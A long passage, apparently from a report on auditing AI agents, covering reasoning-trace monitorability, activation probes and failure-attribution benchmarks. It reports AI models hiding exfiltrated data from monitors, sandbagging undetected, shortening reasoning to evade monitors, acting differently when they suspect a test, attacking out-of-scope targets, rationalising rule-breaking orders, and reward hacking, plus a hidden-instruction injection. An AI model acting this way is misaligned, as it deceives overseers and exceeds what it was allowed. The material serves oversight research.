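Ariadne's score has another weakness for agents because it compares whole answers. Two letters that differ only in the address might get a similarity of 0.97, and the test would record a violation even though the alteration had changed the detail that mattered. For an agent's actions, comparing the recipient, amount or address directly would make more sense.

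### When a task needs the text

The best reason to keep reading written reasoning is that some tasks are too long for a model to do without it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. When a problem needs more steps than that, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does when multiplying two long numbers on paper, so the text is part of the computation. Li and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who distinguish reasoning that serves as computation from reasoning that merely rationalises, and who argue that live monitoring depends more on monitorability than on faithfulness.

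On this view, an agent that needs twenty written steps to plan a theft will probably reveal something about the theft, even if the text leaves out much of what happened inside the model. Khanzadeh's results fit this argument, since reversing a step led to violations in only 20% of the mathematics questions, where the agent had something to calculate. The Hugging Face investigation fits it too, since investigators learned of the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer largely from the agents' reasoning.

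*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), however, describes a limit to this argument. Since reasoning cannot reflect every detail of the computation, the test was only whether a monitor could tell if a given attribute was among the key factors behind the answer. Monitoring still failed in some cases, even on tasks for which the model needed its written reasoning. For example, an agent that compares quotes from five suppliers may have to write out the totals, but it could leave out that it chose a supplier because it was at the top of the list.

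### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI tests its models with a suite that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
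- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask about a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The summary score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor detects by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the negative ones.

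In the tests, OpenAI gave monitors only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions, and monitorability generally rose with the length of the reasoning. Both findings support logging the reasoning when a provider makes it available.

### A newer model that writes less

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the findings as largely based on adversarial tests, in which researchers tell the model to evade its monitors. The system card also shows a decline in ordinary tests, in which nobody told the model to hide anything.

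Most of that decline occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning. The text was more often empty or nearly empty, and it often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests. It remained in two, one on destructive actions and one on how a patient's opinion affects answers to health questions. In these, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the intervention. An auditor who relied on that rationale would misidentify the cause.

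In the health test, an auditor would learn more from the model's final answers than from the reasoning that preceded them. The answers acknowledged the intervention more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement.

Better scores need the same scrutiny. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Astra's actions were easier to detect because it usually put the figures in conspicuous comments in the document's code, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler places such as acrostics and image captions. OpenAI says Astra was no less intent on hiding the violation but was worse at it.

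In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. In one evaluation, telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write disproportionately less, which occasionally allowed it to escape detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal essential reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, and says this is why it was confident in releasing the model. The results of those alignment tests are uncertain because Astra often suspects that it is being tested.

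### How much can a model do without writing?

The argument that long tasks force a model to reveal its reasoning depends on how long a task the model can complete without writing its reasoning down. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without any written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute got about 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

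The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few hard ones to show its limit. Even the low end is above what the same researchers had expected. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

A person would need a few minutes to write the shop's email. The puzzles and calculations in these tests are unlike office work, so the estimate may not apply here. If it does, a model like Astra could choose the parcel and write the email without any reasoning text. OpenAI says it has no current plans to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off, but the task still wouldn't need it. The case for trusting written reasoning is therefore stronger for long investigations than for the short, routine actions that make up most of a customer-service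 log.

One suggested cause of Astra's decline is its architecture. A language model normally passes data through its stack of layers once for each token. A looped model passes the data through the same layers several times, so it can do more internal computation before it writes anything. According to press reports, Astra has a looped design, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested the idea on small open models with an adjustable number of loops. In five of the eight tasks, the user's message contained a correct guess at the answer, and the monitor had to detect whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on it. In the other three, the message contained a condition the model should take into account.

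The score has to allow for a model sometimes giving the right answer without the guess. Suppose the model is right in 30% of runs without the guess and 60% of runs with it. The guess then accounts for at least half of the correct answers in the runs that included it, since (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5. If the monitor flags 40% of all correct answers in those runs, its score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If it flags half or more, it gets the maximum score of 1.

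The researchers doubled the loops from four to eight in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and told it to conceal what had influenced it. Its monitorability then fell on three tasks:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. The declines did not correspond to changes in how often the models solved the tasks. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These results show that extra loops can reduce monitorability on some tasks when a small model is instructed to hide something, but they provide little evidence about whether loops explain the decline in a model as large as Astra.

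*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) warns that a monitor's detection rate in an intervention test can rise without the monitor getting better at detecting answers that the intervention caused. In the example above, a monitor could reach the maximum score by flagging the half of the correct answers that the model would have given anyway.

### What developers could disclose

A company that rents its model can run few of these tests itself, and so depends on what the developer publishes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers of the most advanced models regularly report five things:

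- access to raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with relevant details of the model's architecture;
- how easily a person can read the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4;
- results from a set of faithfulness tests;
- the share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses;
- how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

They ask for a set of faithfulness tests because written reasoning can mislead in several ways and no single test catches them all.

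| How the text can mislead | A test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs to write in order to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the text, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| Particular word choices carry hidden information | Paraphrase the text, and check whether performance falls |

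Davies and Bearman reviewed publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none of the companies had reported all five items. Each item appeared in at least one company's publications, so the proposal looks feasible. But the companies use different tests and mostly private set-ups, which makes their results hard to compare or reproduce. Google DeepMind has described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", while also calling the model's reasoning legible and informative.

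Disclosure may also change behaviour less than its supporters hope. Davies and Bearman expect that disclosing a decline in monitorability would hurt a company's reputation, but they acknowledge that OpenAI released Astra despite publishing the decline. The main benefit for the shop would be learning, before it bought a model, whether the reasoning in its logs was likely to be worth reading.

### A reason written on request

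If the provider releases no reasoning, the middleware can hold each tool call until the agent has explained why the call is necessary and which rules apply. The "reason" field in the log then records the model's reply to another prompt. The middleware has not observed the reason directly, as it observes a database query.

If the layer requests an explanation after the email has gone out, the model writes one that fits the earlier steps in its context, as another model with the same log could. If the layer requests it beforehand, the explanation is in the context when the model chooses its action and may improve the choice. Even then, the model could have been going to take the same action anyway and written the explanation to justify it.

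In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) built a system that requires an agent to check the rules before any important action. Software retrieves the relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions. The agent must name the action, review the rules, reason about whether the action complies, and choose to proceed, correct itself or refer the matter to a person. A log stores the rules, the reasoning and the decision.

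They tested it on a supply-chain system for supermarkets, running each of four scenarios ten times. In one, an agent planned a $45,000 order, although orders above $10,000 needed human approval. In another, a manipulated message led an agent towards an unapproved supplier. The agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds to each action.

The two failures occurred in these two scenarios. Both times, the agent had the right rules and correctly described the conflict in its text, but then reasoned its way to a decision that broke the rules. Bandara and colleagues compare this to people rationalising misconduct. Their results table lists the reasoning as "Complete" in all 40 runs, which means that the text had the required parts and structure. They did not test whether the text reflected what had produced the decision.

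Bandara and colleagues also claim that building rules into an agent's reasoning makes its behaviour more consistent and robust than enforcing them from outside. The experiment didn't test this claim, because it didn't include an external layer for comparison. A simple check that compared $45,000 with the $10,000 limit would have stopped the order every time. They recommend adding deterministic enforcement where an organisation needs certainty. The written check is more useful for rules that need interpretation, such as whether a letter discloses another customer's details, provided that something other than the agent's own explanation decides whether the letter goes out.

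### What an auditor may infer from a logged reason

The auditor should first find out whether the log contains the model's raw reasoning, the provider's summary of it, or an explanation written for users. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop hesitations and changes of mind and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. For example, if the shop's log contains "the customer's parcel is out for delivery", the model might have written "probably out for delivery" in its raw reasoning.

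If the record is intact, the auditor can conclude that the model produced this text at this point in the run. If the harness then put the text in the next prompt, it could also have influenced later steps. The auditor can check any factual statement in the text against the rest of the trace. In the shop's case, the auditor can confirm that the shipping reply listed two parcels, that one was out for delivery to 14 Mill Lane, and that nothing in the reply showed that this parcel was the customer's. This shows that the stated reasoning was bad, whether or not it was the real reason the agent acted.

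An admission in an agent's written reasoning is generally more informative than an omission. If an agent writes that it is about to exceed its instructions and then does so, the auditor has good reason to believe that the model had represented the limit in some form. But a factor the text doesn't mention may still have decided the action, as the studies of hints and the health test on Astra show.

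A mention of a rule in the agent's reasoning is also not evidence that the agent complied with it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks and examined a group of runs that were especially likely to tempt it to go beyond the tasks' scope. In all of these runs, the model considered the scope in its reasoning, but it often went on to attack targets outside it. An auditor has to compare the agent's actions with the rule.

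Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about written reasoning should list each link the claim depends on and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. One such claim is that the agent quoted 14 Mill Lane because it identified the parcel out for delivery as the customer's. The shop's log supports the link from the shipping reply to the address, but the link from the stated reason to the model's choice is only assumed.

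The shop could test that assumption without access to the model's internals. It could run the drafting step twenty times with the two parcels in their original order in the shipping reply, and twenty times with the order reversed. If the letter nearly always quotes the parcel out for delivery, wherever it appears in the list, that supports the logged reason. If the letter nearly always quotes whichever parcel comes last, the model was following the order of the list and the logged reason was wrong.

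## Can the layer see what happens inside the model?

Rerunning the drafting step with the parcels in a different order would show which input the letter depends on, but not what the model computed to produce it. Someone has to read the model's activations to learn that. Whether the middleware can read them depends first on what the provider sends it.

### What a customer receives

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty methods of governing AI models on their readiness for use while the models run. The ratings draw on documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service as of 22 May 2026. None of the four offered activation monitoring through its API, the interface a customer's software uses to call the model.

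The table combines that finding with more recent documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Thinking*) and Google (*Gemini thinking*). The last row covers gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, and draws on OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

| Model and date | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted block | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted (November 2026) | No | On request, for models that support it | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the response | No (May 2026) |
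| Anthropic, hosted (November 2026) | No | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones | Yes | No (May 2026) |
| Google, hosted (September 2026) | No | On request | Yes | No (May 2026) |
| gpt-oss, on the operator's own machines (undated guide) | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, with extra code |

Two entries differ from Ansari's. Ansari reports that Anthropic returns raw reasoning to customers who ask for it, but Anthropic says no display setting returns it. The difference may come from older models. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. Ansari found only an encrypted signature in the programming interface of Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, but Google's documentation for the Gemini API also describes optional summaries.

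Ansari rates monitoring of written reasoning as "currently deployable", which means only that at least one major provider sells some version of it. A second rater gave it a more cautious rating.

On Anthropic's newer models, the reasoning field is empty by default, and the developer has to ask for a summary to fill it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent to read its reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. The shop's log would also lack the reasoning text if its developer never changed the setting.

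When the summary is switched on, a different model writes it. On several recent Claude models, the summarised view also includes progress updates, which are short notes written for the person watching the agent. Nothing distinguishes these updates from summaries of reasoning, so an auditor could mistake a status message for the model's reasoning. If middleware instead prompts the agent to write out its internal reasoning in the reply, the request may be refused, because Anthropic treats some such requests as attempts to extract the reasoning.

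The encrypted block contains the reasoning, but only the provider can read it. The harness sends the block back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The shop could store the block and use a hash to show that nobody had altered it since, but an auditor would still need the provider's help to read it.

These blocks also limit what the middleware can change. Suppose the layer masks an address in an earlier tool result after the model has reasoned about it. With GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI then removes the reasoning that followed the edited text from the model's context, while Anthropic's newest models may reject the request. Masking meant only to protect customers' data could therefore change what the agent does next, so the layer should mask the data before the model first reads it.

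All three providers charge for the full reasoning and report its length in tokens. The middleware can log this count even when it receives none of the reasoning text. A very low count would reveal cases like those in OpenAI's tests of Astra, where the model wrote almost nothing for a monitor to read.

### The simplest instrument

An activation is a list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes at one layer for one token. Each layer takes in the vector and adds to it, and the last layer's version determines the next token. The numbers have no labels, so interpreting them requires a tool that relates them to something a person can understand.

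The simplest is a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. With h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), w = (2, 1, 0.5) and b = −0.7, w·h + b is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 1.0, which gives p = 0.73. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

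Finding w and b requires labelled examples. If the shop ran its own model, it could collect 2,000 drafts and have employees mark each one that discloses another customer's details. For each draft, the shop would save the activation at a chosen layer just before the model began writing. Software would then adjust w and b until p was high for the marked drafts and low for the rest. The shop would hold back some drafts from training to test the probe.

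A score of 0.73 means, at best, that about 73% of similar drafts with that score contained a leak, not that the model is 73% sure it is leaking an address. The shop can read the score this way only if it has checked the scores against new cases in which leaks are about as common as in real letters. If half of the training drafts contained leaks but only one real letter in a thousand does, the score will be far too high.

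The probe may also have learned the wrong thing. If most of the leaks in the training set followed long shipping replies, w might detect long replies. Even a probe that detects the right information shows only that the activations contain it, and the model may not use it for the letter. To find out, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### Reading and changing Claude's unspoken words

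In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that does both. They looked for concepts that a model holds internally and could put into words, whether or not it does. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their instrument, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, needs no labelled examples. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

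J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The fraction measures how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t would alter the final layer's activation at the same or a later token t′. E is the average over token positions and a thousand texts. Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's last step, which converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words.

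When Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used this concept, the researchers exchanged the part of the activation that corresponded to "spider" with the part for "ant" and left the rest alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps in many other tasks:

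| Task | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital, language or continent of France | France to China | The answers became those for China |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | The model continued in Spanish |
| State the length of a line of text | Numbers in the forties to the sixties | 46 became 65 |
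| Continue the text with lines of the right length | Numbers in the forties to the sixties | The line break stayed in the same place |

The swaps often failed. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a broader test, which included the questions about France, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swap failed mostly where the original concept had registered only weakly in the lens.

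The Spanish passage shows why a lens reading alone is not evidence of a cause. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task with these passages, but the swap changed the answer only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. The intervention shows that this representation did not keep the model writing in Spanish when it continued the passage, although an auditor who saw only the lens reading might conclude that it did.

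The lines of text show the opposite problem, in which the lens misses information the model is using. When the model simply continued the text, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length, it did represent the number in a form the lens could read. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked or ignored some piece of information.

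The researchers also checked whether the part of the activation that the lens reads affects the model's answer more than the rest. They built a probe for each unspoken concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, then split the probe into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The part the lens could express accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from acting through the part the lens reads, swapping it changed the answer in 6% of trials.

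In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens concepts at each token, except words the model was about to say. When they did this across many layers, the model became almost unable to answer questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider, but it could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, which supports the view that written reasoning can be part of the computation.

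Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude reproduces the whole architecture that some neuroscientists attribute to the conscious brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. They write that the lens "only approximately and incompletely captures" the structure they are looking for. What it reads accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The basic version can name only concepts that correspond to a single token.

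That last limit would affect the shop, because "14 Mill Lane" takes several tokens. An engineer with access to the model might instead see "depot" in the lens while the model drafted the letter. This would suggest that the model had represented the other parcel's location, but not that it had considered and rejected that parcel. The engineer could swap "depot" for another place and see whether the letter changed.

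### What a developer can look for

The lens also helps find problems that a model's output conceals. In some of the study's tests of Claude's behaviour, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the lens although the model did not write them. In another example, Sonnet 4.5 read search results that contained hidden instructions, and the lens showed that the model had internally flagged them as an attack. A log of the agent's actions would show only that it had received the search results and what it did next.

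Some tests also produced "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model identified the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these concepts, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. This is useful to developers because a model that treats a situation as a test may behave better than it would in real use. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's alignment results for Astra. But removing a concept puts the model in an artificial state, so the resulting behaviour is a reason to investigate, not proof of what the model would do for a customer.

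The researchers also examined two models that had learned to misbehave in training. One exploited the biases of the system that scored its answers, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other was disposed to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers already knew what was wrong with both models. If a model's faults were unknown, someone would have to decide whether "trick" referred to the model's plan, a user's request or an unrelated topic.

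### From a reading to an audit record

If the shop ran an open-weight model and wanted to record a probe score for each letter, it would need to add code to the software that runs the model. That code would calculate the score and send it to the middleware. The entry would have to identify the model's exact weights, the layer, the token, the probe version and the warning threshold so that someone could check the score later.

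The shop would also need evidence that the probe works on its own model and its own letters. A published result for another model would not be enough, nor would a test from before the model's latest round of training. Gurnee and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant changes what appears in the lens. After that training, for example, safety concerns can appear while the model is still reading the user's message. For the record to support a claim about causes, the shop would also have to run interventions.

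The reliability of a warning depends on the probe's error rates. A probe might catch 90% of letters that disclose another customer's details and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If 10 of the shop's 10,000 letters disclose such details, the probe would flag 9 of those and about 200 harmless letters, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. The shop could use the warnings to choose which letters an employee should read, but a single warning would be poor evidence that a letter contained a leak.

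Storage depends on what the shop wants to keep. Take a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, at two bytes each. Every token then produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations:

| What the shop keeps for 4,000 tokens | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations from all layers | 5.2 gigabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 66 megabytes |
| One probe score per token, at four bytes each | 16 kilobytes |

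For comparison, the average record in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment was 524 bytes. Scores take little space to store, but an auditor who has only the scores cannot apply a better probe to the same run.

The shop could instead keep the exact tokens and a copy of the weights, and recompute the activations when an auditor asks. This would take much less storage for a long log. The recomputed activations might differ slightly between machines, and they would miss any effect of data left in the server's cache, which Shah and Kathrotia found could change a later decision.

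### Who could do this today

A developer such as Anthropic can do all this with its own models, and so can an organisation that runs an open-weight model and has staff with the right skills. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, so the method does not require access to Claude. Validating an instrument for a particular business task would take much more work than reproducing an example.

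The shop can't do any of this because it rents its model. It doesn't have the weights to recompute the activations, or the raw reasoning tokens that the calculation would also need. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company would not solve the problem by itself, because the activations would still be on the host's servers.

A provider could run a probe itself and return the score with each answer, but the shop would then have to trust the provider's account of its own model. Special hardware can attest which software and model produced an output, but Ansari found no provider that offered this through its model API, and estimates that it would take two to three years to integrate. Some models activate only a few of their specialised parts, called experts, for each token. A record of which experts were activated is simpler than hardware attestation, but Ansari found no provider that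 let customers see one.

A middleware vendor might offer to run the shop's log through an open model and read that model's activations instead. Those activations would show how the open model processes the text, which could be quite different from how the rented model processed it when it chose the wrong parcel.

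## Can a reviewer find the fault in a complete trace?

The shop can keep a complete trace of the run that produced the letter, even though it can't read its rented model's activations. Someone then has to read the trace and find the agent and the step that caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. Traces are long and experts are expensive, so most experiments give the task to a language model, called the judge.

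### Where the harm appears and where it starts

In the shop's run, the harm appears at step 7, when the agent sends the email. But the agent did nothing wrong at that step, because it sent the approved text to the right customer. The mistake came earlier, and how much earlier depends on the definition of a mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts a mistake in a failed run as decisive if replacing it with a correct action, with all the earlier steps unchanged, would have made the run succeed. When a run contains several such mistakes, the earliest one is the decisive step. A spelling mistake in the shop's letter would not be decisive, since correcting it would leave the stranger's address in place.

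By this definition, the decisive step is probably step 4, where the agent wrote the wrong parcel's address into the first draft. An investigator could also argue that it was step 3, because the agent should have asked the shipping service about only one parcel.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that can put the decisive step later. The decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and failure isn't inevitable while a later component still has the job of catching the mistake. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, so the paper attributes the failure to the verifier. If the employee counts as the shop's verifier, the decisive step is the approval at step 6.

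| Step | What a correction would have changed | Why an investigator might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Shipping query | The reply would have listed only the customer's parcel | It is the earliest step that could have prevented the harm |
| 4. First draft | The letter would have described the right parcel | It is the earliest clear mistake |
| 6. Approval | The employee would have sent the draft back | It was the last check that could have caught the mistake |
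| 7. Sending | The email would have stayed in the shop | The harm appears here, but the agent followed its approval |

Three reviewers could choose steps 3, 4 and 6 from the same complete trace without any of them misreading it.

Zhang and colleagues' definition also assumes that every action after the corrected step is correct. Taken literally, this could make the first mistake in a run decisive even if it was harmless, because the later mistakes are assumed to be corrected too. Their annotators had to judge from the logs which mistake had led to the failure, without rerunning the agents.

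### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The agents had to answer practical questions by browsing the web, reading files or running code. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own first labels as uncertain, then discussed those cases until they agreed.

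The main judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the researchers tested it in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first decisive mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives the results when the researchers also gave the judge the correct answer to the original question. Logs from the generated systems had at most ten steps, while those from the hand-built system had up to 130.

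| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

The best accuracy reported in the paper's summary is 53.5% for finding the agent at fault and 14.2% for finding the faulty step. Both figures are averages that include tests where the judge did not have the correct answer. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step. On the short logs, the judge that read everything at once was less accurate about the step than a random guess. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

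The judge was more useful for narrowing the search. On the hand-built system's logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labelled mistake in 43.1% of cases. All three methods also identified which agent had caused the most failures across those logs. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but the shop's manager could not use it to find out what went wrong with one letter.

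### What a fuller trace adds

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes it impossible to attribute the failure reliably in at least 21% of cases. The shop would have the same problem if it had kept the letter but not the shipping reply, because nobody could tell whether the model had chosen the wrong parcel or the service had sent the wrong address.

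TraceElephant is a new benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three systems, including one coding agent that works alone. Middleware intercepted every request to the model, every response and the tool interactions that followed. Each trace also includes metadata such as the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the traces to see how much each part helped. The results below are for a judge that could search the trace and retrieve the fields it needed.

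| What the judge received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 76%, is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. This increase supports recording prompts and tool results, but even with the full trace, the judge missed the labelled step in about seven out of ten runs. The judge also had the correct answer to the agents' task, and without it, accuracy in identifying the step fell to 26.1%.

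The result depends on the judge as well as the trace. Among the models Chen and colleagues compared, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did better than the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. More recent models might find more faults in the same traces.

### When more than one answer is defensible

Part of the difficulty may come from the labels. When experts first labeled the failures in TraceElephant independently, their agreement score was 0.72 for which agent was at fault and 0.64 for which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so the final answer key lists one step for each failure and does not record the disagreement.

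*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements between its annotators. Three experts, hired after passing an interview and a labelling test, independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. For each step, they explained why it was a mistake and what the agent should have done. They disagreed on which step had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases.

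Many of these differences arise because reviewers disagree about how the agents should have approached the task. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to search the web first, while the other accepted starting with code. A developer can start with the steps that all three experts considered faulty, because In and colleagues rank each step by the share of experts who marked it.

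They also asked language models for several attributions of each failure and compared these with the experts' labels and reasons. The models' answers matched the experts' different views well. In and colleagues conclude that results on Who&When were poor because it assumes every failure has a single correct answer, not because the models lack ability.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A judge that blamed the employee's approval for the shop's letter would score zero if the answer key listed step 4, and that score would understate how useful the judge is. But a judge has an easier task when it can give several answers, each of which may match any of several labels, than when it must name a single step, because even random guesses would match more often.

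A report on the letter should therefore state what the reviewer thinks ought to have happened, because a claim like "Step 6 was the fault" is hard to check. If the report says "The employee should have compared the address with the customer's record," another reviewer can check whether the shop's instructions to employees required that comparison.

### Current models as judges

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models on part of Who&When. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

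| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages fit a test set of about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the last column is probably a single log. Because that test set is only part of the benchmark, the scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's, which cover all of it. Even the best of these judges missed the labelled step in almost half of the short logs and about 60% of the long ones. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, and the logs lack the inputs that helped the judge in TraceElephant.

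Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models contain more information about the failure than they put in their answers. They trained linear probes on the activations of seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The probe scored each step of a log using the activation at the step's last token, and the step with the highest score was the prediction. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

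The name may be too strong. Unlike the prompted model, the probe was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, so it could have learned that labelled mistakes tend to come at a certain point in a run or from a certain kind of agent. In Zhao's tests, position alone was a useful clue to the faulty step.

A second experiment, grafting, tested whether the information could improve the model's own answer. Attention heads are the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens. The researchers used labelled logs to find heads that concentrated on the faulty step. On new logs, the software counted the step each of these heads weighted most heavily as a vote, then pushed the model's answer towards the step with the most votes. The Qwen model's accuracy rose to 30.2% on the short logs and from 7.1% to 10.7% on the long ones. The heads therefore carried useful information, but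 the researchers had to select the heads and insert the result, neither of which a company could do if it used a rented model as its judge.

### Running the step again

A reviewer who suspects a particular cause can test it by counterfactual replay. The shop would do this in four steps:

1. Restore the run to the point just before the suspected mistake, with the same prompt, memory, permissions, model version and settings.
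2. Change one input.
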